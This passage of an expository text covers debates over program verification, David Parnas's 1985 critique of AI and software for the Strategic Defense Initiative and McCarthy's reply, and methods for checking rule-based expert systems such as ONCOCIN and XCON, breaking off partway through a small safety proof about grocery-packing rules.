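Many readers were delighted, and some wrote to congratulate the journal, including Pomerantz and Glazer (1979) in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Another reader, Richard Hill, thought errors in specifications were more serious than coding errors. In his experience, programmers could usually fix a coding error easily once they had found it, but a wrong specification could force them to rewrite much of the system.

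Hill cited a survey of 69 organisations whose data-processing staff spent 48% of their hours maintaining and improving existing programs. Of that time, 17% went to emergency fixes and routine debugging, and 40% to improvements that users had requested. Some of those requests probably reflected new needs rather than mistakes in the original specification, but a proof would not have prevented either. Dijkstra listed this kind of objection in his foreword to Gries's book and remarked that it typically came from people who had not mastered the techniques. His remark does not address Hill's point that Q may not be what people want.

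Joshua Turner, another letter writer, argued that a specification a computer can read is itself a program, about as long as the one it describes and just as likely to contain errors. That may be true of a computer catalogue with hundreds of special cases, but not of division or sorting, where Q fits on one line and is much easier to check than the program.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for his work on proofs about programs, replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that an election can't decide which. He compared programmers who could only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only try out a theorem on a few diagrams. In a later note on his reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. He thought they had compared sensible engineering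 with the most naive form of verification, though he admitted that this form had quite a few supporters at the time.

In one of the letters, Harvey Abramson asked who would verify the program that did the verifying. Dijkstra had conceded a similar point about mathematics early in his career, in a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes. He wrote that someone who has proved a theorem still has to prove that the proof is flawless, then prove that the second proof is flawless, and so on without end.

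Machine-checked proof has greatly reduced this problem but not removed it. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof, usually with a small core that experts can examine closely and reuse for thousands of proofs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had published a flawed proof of. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof for seL4, the central part of an operating system. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines of C.

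People no longer have to read every step of such a proof to have good reason to believe it, though De Millo and colleagues were right that hardly anyone would read one for pleasure. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. In its proved core, they found none of the kinds of errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

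Proof assistants, and the AI systems that now write many of the proofs for them, help with the second question about proof, whether anyone can find one. People still have to read Q and argue about whether it is right, so the specification still needs the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. A proof assistant would be no help with the customer's letter until somebody had written a Q.

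The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in a 1988 article, "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He argued that mathematical proof applies to abstract objects, whereas a running program is a physical process in a machine, so no proof about the program's text can guarantee what a chip will do. One of his targets was Hoare's 1969 article "An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming", which opens by calling programming an exact science and says that one can, in principle, work out all the consequences of running a program from its text.

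Hardware sometimes breaks the assumptions behind a proof. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents would still be valid, but it would not describe a computer with those chips.

Ten computer scientists, including Gries, protested that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of verification. The usual answer to him is that a proof shows what a program will do if the hardware works as described, and that engineers then test the hardware. Later in his 1969 article, Hoare also said that the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in a proved program. Fetzer was right that the guarantee is conditional, but so is a calculation that a bridge will stand, which assumes that the steel is as strong as the supplier claims. His objection applies to every program that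 runs on a physical computer, so it gives no reason to expect less from proofs about AI than from proofs about sorting, except where an AI system's proof needs further assumptions about cameras, motors or streets.

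## The 1985 dispute over AI in missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. It needed *battle-management software* to detect an attack, work out where each missile was heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had hit. In May 1985 the programme's managers asked the software engineer David Parnas to join a panel advising on this software for $1,000 a day, as Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. On 28 June he resigned and submitted eight short essays, later published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

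One of Parnas's essays was about AI, which some people in the programme expected to succeed where programmers could not. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said "A human programmer can't do this", and predicted that new AI systems would write and debug the software. Neumann (1985) published this remark and much of the argument that followed in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an online digest he moderated. Parnas expected little help from AI, and he began his case by asking what people meant by the term.

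### AI-1 and AI-2

Parnas found two quite different definitions in common use. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence. AI-2 is heuristic or rule-based programming, in which developers study human experts, usually by asking them for their rules, and write a program that follows those rules. Because AI-1 is defined by the problem and AI-2 by the technique, a program can meet one definition without meeting the other.

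His example of AI-1 without AI-2 was a speech recogniser based on Bayesian mathematics. For a recorded sound s, such a program compares possible phrases w and picks the one with the highest value of:

> P(w) × P(s given w)

P(w) is the probability of the phrase before anyone hears the recording, and P(s given w) is the probability that someone saying the phrase would produce that sound. If "ice cream" and "I scream" fit a recording equally well, but the program's users say "ice cream" 50 times as often, the program picks "ice cream". The program is AI-1 because recognising speech used to require a person, but it isn't AI-2, because its method comes from probability theory and nobody had to ask listeners how they recognise speech.

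His opposite example was a program that uses heuristics to write parsers, which divide source code into its parts. For languages with precedence grammars, an exact algorithm for producing a parser already existed. A heuristic program for that job is AI-2 because of its technique, but not AI-1, because the problem no longer needs human intelligence.

AI-2 is very close to the narrow definition of AI. AI-1 includes seeing and speaking, as the broad definition does, but it isn't a study of the principles of intelligence. It is more like Minsky's definition, which Sloman criticised for describing what a machine does but not how it does it.

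Parnas had seen some outstanding AI-1 work. He said it used the same sound scientific methods as work nobody called AI, and he could find no technique unique to it. Most of it was specific to one problem, so an engineer could not learn how to recognise a warhead by studying a good speech recogniser.

This conclusion depends heavily on his definition. If the problems in AI have in common only that they once needed human intelligence, there is no reason to expect one technique to solve them all. Someone who defines AI as the study of general principles would look for shared techniques in search or in ways of representing knowledge. McCarthy had complained in his review of Lighthill's survey that its categories left out this study, and Parnas's two definitions also leave it out.

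### Why he trusted rule-based programs least

Parnas called the AI-2 approach dangerous. He said the rules people give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones don't handle, which usually produces a program whose behaviour is poorly understood and hard to predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones.

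Suppose an expert says that decoys are light balloons, which cool faster in space than heavy warheads. A programmer writes a rule that any object that cools quickly is a decoy. A colleague points out that an attacker could put a heater in a balloon, so the programmer adds a rule about objects that stay warm. Another colleague says the attacker might hide a warhead inside a balloon, so the programmer adds a third rule. Anyone reading these rules can see why each one makes sense, but not which disguises the programmer has missed.

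Feigenbaum had wanted each of MYCIN's rules to make sense to a specialist on its own, which makes expert systems look like the part of AI most open to proof. Parnas put the same kind of program at the bottom of his ranking. Both observations could be right, because a person can understand every rule in a program and still be unable to predict what hundreds of them will do together.

Parnas gave little evidence, though. He wrote that whenever he had closely examined an AI-2 researcher's claims, the heuristics had handled a few obvious cases but failed in general, and that the researcher would demonstrate the obvious cases impressively and leave the others to future work. Parnas named no researchers or programs, so readers could not check this.

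He discussed only one expert system, R1, which configured VAX computers. He said that people always cited it as the example of an expert system doing real work for anyone but its developers. He had read that it was a nightmare to maintain, and he believed that good software engineering could produce a better program because the VAX was made of well-understood components. His belief is plausible, though DEC's own conventional programs for the job had failed.

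His other objection was specific to missile defence. Developers of expert systems interview people who can already do the job and copy how they do it. Parnas doubted that anyone could look at missiles in flight and reliably tell the warheads from the decoys, so developers might have no experts to interview.

### What a proof would have been about

In a separate essay, Parnas considered whether mathematical proof could make the software reliable. He reported that the proved programs he had seen were well under 500 lines long and did easily defined mathematical jobs. He had never seen a proof for something like a model of the earth's gravity, which is larger and has a less tidy specification. The Fletcher report, an official study of missile defence, had estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million instructions.

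He objected mainly to the lack of a specification, rather than to the software's size. Even if someone wrote one, he said, there would be no way to prove that a program satisfying it would do what people expected. Fire-control software needs assumptions about the targets, and the enemy could change some of the targets' characteristics on the day of the battle. Nobody could predict which sensors, computers and communication links would still be working.

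He also distrusted long proofs that only their authors had read, as De Millo and colleagues had six years earlier. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and that attempt relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. He concluded that he could not imagine a convincing proof of even a small part of the SDI software, and would not know what it meant if he had one.

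Some of these limits have loosened considerably since 1985. The seL4 proof, for example, covers a program many times longer than any that Parnas had seen proved. In 2015 researchers completed machine-checked proofs for programs that run on several computers and tolerate crashes and lost messages. Those researchers could list the failures their programs had to handle, but in a missile attack the enemy chooses what the program must handle, so the input condition P would have to describe weapons and tactics that the enemy is trying to keep secret.

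### How much depended on the definition of AI

Parnas's case against the SDI software would have been almost as strong without the essay on AI. The missing specification and the lack of a realistic test or time to fix errors during an attack would be problems for any program, however its developers wrote it. He said that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted and the software engineering methods he had helped to develop.

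In the essay on AI, he mainly argued that AI would not solve these problems. He criticised AI-2 as a way of building programs, and the same criticism would apply equally to a payroll program that grew by adding exceptions. He also thought that automatic programming, in which software generates a program from a specification, would not help when people lacked the information to write a specification they could trust.

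The panel seems to have agreed with him about AI. The computer scientist Jim Horning spent a day with its members in August 1985, and Neumann printed his account. According to Horning, they accepted that present techniques could not produce the software in the Fletcher report, and that AI, automatic programming and program verification together would not solve the problem. They hoped to make it easier by designing the whole system around what software could do. Some suggested accepting lower reliability, and one comment was that the system only had to be a credible deterrent and didn't have to work.

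Such a change would weaken the output condition Q. Reagan had asked for a defence that made missiles obsolete, but a system that stopped half of them might still discourage an attack. Parnas and his opponents were therefore sometimes arguing about different specifications.

At a public debate at MIT that autumn, Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, defended designing the system around the software. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) summarises his case as being that a hierarchy of separate modules is well understood, easier to build and easier to test. Parnas replied, in effect, that the design didn't matter because nobody could test whether the system met its requirements. According to Bowyer's *Video Review*, he said it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". Bowyer thought Seitz had not refuted this. Bowyer seems to be right, since modules that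 pass their own tests may still share a wrong assumption about the enemy.

Martin Moore, a military software analyst, quantified a similar problem in a September issue of Neumann's *Forum on Risks*. If 100 armed satellites each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, at least 80 will almost always work. But if an attacker finds a trick that fools one satellite and has a 90% chance of fooling each of the others, Moore calculated that the chance of at least 20 of the 100 responding correctly is about 0.2%. Adding satellites that run the same software offers little protection against a mistake in that software.

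### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had named AI and helped found the study of proofs about programs, thought Parnas and other critics were claiming an authority they did not have. In a Stanford bulletin board post that Neumann reprinted, he wrote that no accepted principle of computer science shows that a mathematically possible program cannot be written and debugged. He took no position on whether SDI was feasible, though he hoped it would work.

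McCarthy wrote several drafts of this argument that summer. In a draft letter dated 31 July, he compared SDI with the program that AT&T used when the United States changed to electronic telephone switching (McCarthy, 1985). He said the AT&T program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on. In his notes from three days earlier, *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he had given its size as only about 10 million instructions.

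Even the larger figure would show only that size alone does not make a program unreliable. Bowyer listed six properties that make a system hard to design and test, including an intelligent adversary and sensor data gathered in uncontrolled conditions. SDI had all six, while telephone switching fully shared only the need to respond in real time. Telephone callers, for example, don't disguise their calls to defeat the exchange. Telephone companies could also repair their systems after a failure. In January 1990 AT&T's engineers took about nine hours to restore long-distance service after a software fault disrupted calls, and a missile attack would have been over long before then.

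Moore offered a closer comparison, a system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets heading for populated areas. He had written most of its central software. Nobody could test it fully without blowing up a rocket on purpose, yet he considered the risk of failure acceptably low. His example is a good reason not to demand a full test of every emergency system. But the people at Cape Canaveral know which rockets they are launching, and those rockets aren't designed to evade the system.

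McCarthy proposed two ways to check the SDI software. Developers could simulate attacks more demanding than a real one, and they could prove parts of the program correct and have a computer check the proofs. He recognised in his notes that the proofs would also need the simulated environment to be written as a program. Such a proof would show how the defence performs against the simulated enemy, so its value would depend on how closely the real enemy resembled the simulation.

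A week later, in a draft *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he objected to a report in *Science* about "inherent limitations" in software reliability and to a claim that nobody could write 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. He was right that no theorem sets such a limit. He also pointed out in his notes that nobody yet knew what the software had to do, because the sensors and weapons were still being researched. He concluded that critics could not know the task was impossible, while Parnas thought the same uncertainty meant nobody could know the software would work.

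### Whether a program works and whether anyone can know

Parnas replied that McCarthy had criticised something he hadn't read. In the message that Neumann printed, he said he had never argued that the program could not be written and debugged. He was making the "much weaker and safer" claim that nobody could know it had been debugged. A program may be correct even if nobody has good reason to believe it is.

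He gave two reasons. The first was that even the shortest mathematical description of what such software does is very long. Adding a little weight to a bridge makes it bend only a little more, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest, but changing one digit in a program's input can make it follow a completely different path. The second was that people could not know whether the specification was right.

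The argument from size is weaker than the argument about the specification, which doesn't depend on how clever the design is. A program can handle infinitely many inputs and still have a short proof, as the sorting program does, and Parnas could not rule out that somebody would find a compact design for missile defence.

McCarthy's claim in Neumann's September issue did address knowledge. He wrote that if the physics permitted a good defence, people could write the programs and verify them, though he expected this to be quite difficult. Besides computer-checked proofs, he wanted developers to concentrate on preventing the most serious bugs and to have many people go over the critical parts. These methods would help developers find mistakes in the program. The reviewers' discussions might also reveal mistakes in the specification, but developers would still not learn what decoys the enemy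 had built.

Peter Karp, who also posted to the Stanford board, thought the demand for a principle missed the point. According to Neumann's digest, he assumed McCarthy would agree that bugs in the system could leave cities open to attack, and that existing theory could not prove such a complex program correct. Karp conceded that the theory did not show proofs to be impossible either. He concluded that professionals had to judge from experience how likely current methods were to produce software reliable enough for the risk. He said this judgment was subjective, but that people who had built complex systems were among the best placed to make it.

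This describes most decisions about new machines better than McCarthy's standard does. An engineer can refuse to approve an untested bridge without proving that it will fall. In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton found that physicists discussed Star Wars in terms of simple systems that obey fundamental laws, while computer professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce them. McCarthy was asking his colleagues for such a law, but their case rested mostly on experience.

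In a December draft of his *Statement on SDI*, he later proposed testing that experience by finding out what share of past failures, delays and extra costs in large projects had come from software. His impression, which he admitted came from reading newspapers, was that hardware caused far more trouble. The survey would have been useful evidence on Karp's question, though it would have covered systems that people could mostly test and repair before they depended on them.

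McCarthy also suspected that the critics were simply against American defence policy. That fits Parnas poorly, because he had worked with the US Navy since the early 1970s. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts by speaking out. By then he did hold strong political views and no longer wanted to work for the US military. Whether anyone could have specified an enemy's decoys did not depend on either man's politics. The United States never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so neither man's view was tested in battle.

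### Parnas's rule for heuristics

Parnas kept making his argument about AI after the SDI dispute. Parnas (1988), in *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence*, described many AI techniques as "cut and try" methods that would not lead to trustworthy products. He thought conventional analysis could solve many of the problems people were using these techniques for.

In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) explained where some of this distrust came from. He had asked two senior colleagues, Allen Newell and Robert Floyd, for examples of good and bad doctoral theses. Both named the same thesis, an AI program that generated parsers, Newell as the good example and Floyd as the bad one. Newell liked it because it showed AI solving a practical problem. Floyd objected that nobody could say which grammars it handled, and he could prove that existing mathematical methods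 handled more. Parnas probably had this kind of program in mind in 1985 when he gave a heuristic parser generator as his example of AI-2.

The 2017 article also says when heuristics are safe. A program may use one to choose among solutions that its specification accepts, or to decide the order in which it presents them. It may also use one to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists. Parnas (2018), in *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, reduced this to the principle that the correctness of the result must not depend on the heuristic choices being correct.

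The principle gives clear answers for several kinds of program.

| Program | Does a bad heuristic choice make the result wrong? |
|---|---|
| Configures a computer, then checks the result against every condition for a correct configuration | No, because the check rejects a bad configuration |
| Plans a round trip by always going to the nearest unvisited city | No if any complete trip is acceptable, yes if the trip must be the shortest |
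| Chooses drugs as MYCIN did | Yes, because nothing checks whether the choice suits the patient |
| Uses AI to write a proof, then has a proof assistant check it | No, provided the checker is sound and the theorem is the intended one |

This is a better guide than AI-1 or AI-2 because it depends on what the specification requires and whether something enforces it. It can lead to different answers for two programs that both consist of rules from experts. It also lets Parnas judge a program without first deciding whether it is AI.

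Parnas sometimes asked for a definition anyway. In a published letter, *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Uri Kartoun proposed that computer scientists develop a formula for AI's risks, modelled on the equation astronomers use to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Parnas answered that without a definition of AI, no formula could reliably predict the risk of using it. That is a fair objection to a single number for the whole field, but engineers can estimate how often a particular braking system fails without agreeing on what AI means.

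### His doubts and the AI of 2026

By 2017 Parnas had extended his criticism from experts' rules to programs that learn. He wrote that machine-learning algorithms are heuristic and may fail in unusual situations, and that conventional programs are generally more efficient than neural networks. He also said that character recognition was unsolved, which was why websites could keep programs out by asking visitors to type distorted letters.

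He was wrong about what these methods could do. Google had already reported in 2014 that a neural network could read its hardest distorted-text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. Neural networks now recognise speech, translate, write software and prove new theorems, and for many of these tasks nobody has a conventional program that works nearly as well. His advice to analyse the problem properly instead of letting a program learn assumes that someone can do the analysis. People tried for decades to do this for reading handwriting and finding pedestrians, and got much worse results than programs that learn.

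Parnas's doubts about trust have held up better. By 2019 researchers had tested the obstacle detector in Baidu's Apollo self-driving software by adding ten random points outside the driving area to scans from its laser sensor. The detector missed an obstacle in 27 of 1,000 tests. In 24 of those 27, one added point was enough to cause the miss, although each scan normally contained more than 100,000 points. The original scans came from the system's own training data, so the failures did not require the unusual situations Parnas had warned about.

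He also warned that programs which almost always work can be dangerous because people learn to depend on them. This warning matters more as programs improve. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians will never be used on the road, but people may stop checking one that misses very few.

AI's success in mathematics fits his rule for heuristics well, because a proof assistant rejects a neural network's bad guesses. Worden's prediction that AI would write software has largely come true, but the ability to write software doesn't provide the trustworthy specification that missile defence lacked.

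The United States is again developing a missile shield, called Golden Dome. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command-and-control system. *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (Easley, 2026) reported that the first large tests concentrated on validating that system's software and the links between sensors and weapons. These tests can show whether a warning reaches the right weapon in time. They can also include every decoy the testers think of, but the enemy may build one they didn't think of.

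## What could be checked in expert systems

Parnas trusted rule-based programs least, although specialists can read their rules more easily than most other code. Three years before he wrote his essays, researchers at Stanford had published a program that searched an expert system's rules for mistakes. Such a checker compares the rules with one another and contains no knowledge of medicine or missiles, so developers can use it before anyone has written a Q.

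### Three rules and twelve cases

Suppose a small expert system advises on a drug called A. It uses three facts about a patient: fever (yes or no), the result of a laboratory culture (positive, negative or unknown) and allergy to A (yes or no). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible cases. The system has three rules:

- R1: if the patient has a fever and a positive culture, give A.
- R2: if the patient has an allergy, do not give A.
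- R3: if the patient has a fever, a positive culture and no allergy, give A.

A checker can list every case with the rules that apply to it.

| Fever | Culture | No allergy | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Positive | R1 and R3: give A | R1: give A. R2: do not give A |
| Yes | Negative | No rule | R2: do not give A |
| Yes | Unknown | No rule | R2: do not give A |
| No | Positive | No rule | R2: do not give A |
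| No | Negative | No rule | R2: do not give A |
| No | Unknown | No rule | R2: do not give A |

Two rules are in *conflict* if they apply to the same case but reach incompatible conclusions. R1 and R2 conflict in one case, when a patient has a fever, a positive culture and an allergy. One rule *subsumes* another if it is more general and reaches the same conclusion, which makes the narrower rule unnecessary. R1 subsumes R3. Two rules are *redundant* if they apply in the same cases and reach the same conclusion, which would happen if somebody entered R3 twice. The duplicate may do no harm until a developer corrects one copy and forgets the other. The table also shows five missing cases, in which no rule applies.

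In a *circular chain*, rules depend on each other's conclusions. Suppose one rule is to give treatment A if the infection is serious, and another is to conclude that the infection is serious if the patient is getting treatment A. A program reasoning backwards could go round this loop forever. To find such loops, a checker draws an arrow from each rule to every rule that uses its conclusion, and looks for a path that returns to its starting point.

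A developer still has to decide what to do about each warning. Deleting R3, the unnecessary rule, would leave the conflict in place. Deleting R1 instead would remove both problems, because R3 already excludes patients with an allergy. Some of the five missing cases may be harmless. A patient with no fever and a negative culture probably doesn't need A, but a doctor might want advice about a patient with a fever and an unknown culture.

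With 30 yes-or-no facts there would be 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. A computer that examined a million cases a second would finish in 18 minutes, but a doctor who took one second to decide the right advice for each case would need 34 years of nonstop work. The checks can't replace the doctor, because they don't show whether A is the right drug. The table would be the same even if A had no effect on the infection.

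### The checker for ONCOCIN

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982) described a checker they developed alongside ONCOCIN. They wanted to find mistakes early, because developers may be unable to run even simple test cases on a new expert system until they have entered all its rules.

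The checker first sorts the rules into groups. Each group determines one quantity in one context, such as the dose of a particular drug within a particular combination of drugs. For each group, the checker then builds a table of combinations of the facts used in the group's conditions. Leaving out facts that matter only to other groups keeps the tables small.

One example had seven rules for the dose of Cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug. They depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. These three conditions gave eight combinations. The checker found a redundancy in one, a conflict in another, and no rule for two more.

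The conflict concerned patients in a later cycle, just after radiation, whose blood counts called for a lower dose. Both rules started with the previous dose or 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, whichever was smaller. The first rule then reduced this amount because of the blood counts, but the second did not. Most readers would suspect the second rule because they understand what "called for a lower dose" means, but the checker could only report that the two rules disagreed.

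For each missing combination, the checker could also draft a new rule in English. It filled in the conditions but left the dose blank for the specialist.

Running the checker regularly during development turned up missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The conflicts and redundancies generally arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a combination that made no sense, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no facts would work better as values of a single fact.

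Suwa and colleagues gave no totals, so it is hard to judge how much the checker improved ONCOCIN. They reported that both the specialists and the programmers found the tables much easier to interpret than individual rules.

ONCOCIN was well suited to this kind of check. Its rules used facts that were known with certainty, and once one rule had set a dose, the program tried no other rules for that dose. The clinic's written treatment plans also specified when and how doctors should change the treatment, so people could compare the rules with them. MYCIN's developers had no written plans like these for choosing antibiotics.

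### Conflicts across several rules

At Lockheed, Nguyen and colleagues wrote a checker called CHECK for expert systems built with the company's own software. Their paper, *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985), lists circular rules, "unreachable" clauses and "dead-end" clauses among the problems CHECK looked for. An unreachable clause is a conclusion that no other rule uses and that answers none of the system's questions. A dead-end clause is a condition that no rule can establish and that the expert system can't ask the user about.

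Nguyen and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, added a search for unnecessary conditions. If one rule prescribes a drug for a fever with a cough, and another prescribes it for a fever without a cough, the condition about the cough is unnecessary. They thought their methods would work for many other rule-based systems.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, reviewed these tools for NASA, which was interested in AI aids for airline pilots. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, described CHECK as reporting a conflict when two rules had the same conditions and contradictory conclusions. That test would miss the conflict between R1 and R2, whose conditions differ. He also pointed out that a conflict can involve more than two rules. Here is one of his examples, shortened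 and with medical labels added:

1. If the patient has a cough or a fever, conclude that there is an infection.
2. If the patient has a fever or passes little urine, conclude that the kidneys are under strain.
3. If there is an infection, give drug D.
4. If the kidneys are under strain, do not give drug D.

No two of these rules have the same conditions, but all four apply to a patient with a fever, so the program derives both "give D" and "do not give D."

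Rushby described a better method, by the researchers Bellman and Walter, that traces each conclusion back to the facts that can produce it. "Give D" follows from a cough or a fever, and "Do not give D" follows from a fever or too little urine. Both conclusions therefore follow for any patient who has a fever, or who has both a cough and too little urine.

The same method can find missing cases. In one of Bellman and Walter's examples, the rules set a variable to "high", "medium" or "false" according to a yes-or-no fact and a whole number. When the fact was false, the rules covered numbers above 20, from 7 to 20, and below 6, but not 6. Bellman and Walter used several pages of algebra to find the gap. Rushby gave the conditions to a theorem prover, which failed to prove that they covered every case. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", the prover found a proof in a couple of seconds.

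That proof covers every whole number, although no table could list them all. A program can therefore sometimes check rules that apply to a large number of cases, if it can reason about the conditions without going through the cases one at a time.

Rushby complained that none of the tools came with a formal definition of consistency. In ordinary logic, "if the patient is allergic, give A" and "if the patient is allergic, do not give A" are consistent, because both statements are true if the patient is not allergic. But as instructions to a program, they are useless for an allergic patient because they contradict each other. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) later developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems.

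The checkers still found real problems. KIC, a checker comparable to CHECK, found seven problems among the 110 rules of a system that diagnosed electrical faults in a satellite. The system then diagnosed only 10 of 14 simulated faults correctly. Its developer also used software to generate the rules from a model of the satellite's electrical system. This version had 75 rules, produced no warnings, diagnosed all 14 faults and took half as long to develop.

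Fourteen faults on one satellite is a small test, but Rushby reasonably concluded from it that people should check the model instead of the rules. The engineers who designed the satellite know how its parts affect one another, so they can judge whether the model is right. Rushby compared hand-written rules to assembly language, the low-level code that programmers stopped using for most purposes once they had better languages.

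### Firing order and certainty scores

The output of a set of rules also depends on the engine that runs them. When several rules apply at once, the engine has to select which to fire first. Suppose the engine running the rules for drug A starts with the rule that has the most conditions and stops after one recommendation. A patient with a fever, a positive culture and an allergy to A matches both R1, which has two conditions, and R2, which has one. The engine fires R1 and recommends A despite the allergy. An engine that fired R2 first would use the same rules to advise against A.

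Suppose a developer decides that R2 is too broad and adds the conditions that a doctor has confirmed the allergy and that the reaction was severe. R2 now has three conditions, so it fires before R1 whenever it applies. The developer meant only to restrict R2 but has also given it priority over R1, even though neither rule refers to the other.

Rushby wanted engines to have a test mode that followed every possible choice of rule, so that developers could see whether the same patient might get two different answers. The expert-system software of the time didn't offer this, but some of it let developers choose between several ways of ordering the rules, and he suggested repeating each test with all of them.

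Certainty scores can also make rules depend on one another. When two rules supported the same conclusion with scores a and b, MYCIN combined them as follows:

> combined score = a + b × (1 − a)

Rule 037 gives a score of 0.8 to the conclusion that an organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If somebody accidentally entered the rule twice, the score would rise to 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96, although the doctor had provided no new evidence. The mistake would also affect later conclusions, such as that of Rule 003, which multiplies its own 0.9 by the certainty of its weakest condition. If that condition is the organism's family, the score for the organism's identity would rise from 0.72 to 0.86.

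The same double counting can happen when one rule subsumes another. But Suwa and colleagues noted that a specialist may have written the narrower rule on purpose, to add a little weight in the cases where it applies. A checker can find the overlap but can't determine whether the specialist intended it.

Interactions like these don't always matter much. MYCIN's developers varied the scores in its rules and found that the exact values made little difference. They had to run the program to learn this, because even a careful reading of the rules would not have shown it.

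### How XCON aged

XCON, first called R1, had a large set of rules that its developers had to keep up to date. Rushby reported that a year after DEC had accepted the program for regular use, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. The acceptance tests had used the most recent orders, many of them trivial, and the people judging the results disagreed about the right way to configure a computer.

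In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that the program had about 6,200 rules, up from 772 in 1980, and that roughly half of them changed every year. They considered its performance satisfactory but said it was becoming harder to change.

DEC kept introducing new products, so even a perfect set of configuration rules would soon have been out of date. XCON's specification, and any proof that XCON met it, would have needed constant revision. Automatic checks for conflicts and gaps in the rules are more useful here, because a computer can repeat them after every change.

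The developers rewrote XCON in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". In the original program, some of the conditions in rules described computers, while others only made the rules fire in the right order. A newcomer could not easily tell them apart. RIME required developers to state which step of the work each rule belonged to, such as proposing an action, ruling one out or carrying one out.

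Other researchers wanted to divide rules into groups and write down their assumptions about the facts each group received from the others. Anyone changing a rule would then need to understand only that rule's group and the written assumptions. Rushby recognised this as information hiding, which Parnas had made famous in ordinary software engineering in the 1970s. Parnas's complaint that rule-based programs grew by piling up exceptions was therefore partly about how people organised the rules, which they could improve.

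### Specifying how badly a program may perform

Rushby agreed that AI software usually came without a specification, but he thought its developers could specify much more than they did. He divided the requirements into three kinds:

- **Service requirements** cover matters such as the format of inputs and outputs, the speed of the program and the explanations it must provide. He thought developers could state these as precisely as for any other software.
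- **Desired competency** is how well the program should do its job, for example diagnosing faults in a machine as well as the factory's experts. He accepted that this might have to remain vague.
- **Minimum competency** is how badly the program is allowed to do its job. He hoped that developers could often state this exactly.

One of his examples was AALPS, an expert system that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define or recognise the best loading plan. But the aircraft must stay balanced when crews drop cargo by parachute, which they sometimes do, moving each item to the door and pushing it out. A second program can calculate the centre of gravity at every stage and reject any plan that takes it outside the permitted range. A proof about AALPS itself, if someone could find one, would guarantee that it never produced such a plan.

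In another example, a program classifies approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile. All the available knowledge about how to do this is in its rules, so there is no separate Q to compare them with. Even so, its developers could require it to classify as hostile any aircraft whose weapons radar has locked on to friendly forces. They could then try to prove that the program always does so.

Rushby worked through a small proof of this kind for three rules from a textbook program that packs groceries. A bag is full when it contains 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones, or an equivalent mixture. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small items up to 2 pounds. The bags may break at 30 pounds, so the safety requirement is that every bag weighs less than that. Checking every possible order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ tests.

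The proof instead uses induction, like the proof of the sorting program. Empty bags are safe. It remains to show that no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one:

1. The first rule puts a large item into a bag that is empty or contains only large items, if the bag is not full. Such a bag holds at most five items, weighing 20 pounds, so it weighs at most 24 pounds afterwards.
2. The second rule does the same for medium items. The bag holds at most 11 of them, weighing 22 pounds, so it too weighs at most 24 pounds afterwards.
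3. The third rule puts a small item into any bag that is not full. A bag with 14 small items may weigh 28 pounds, which is still safe, but another small item can bring it to 30.

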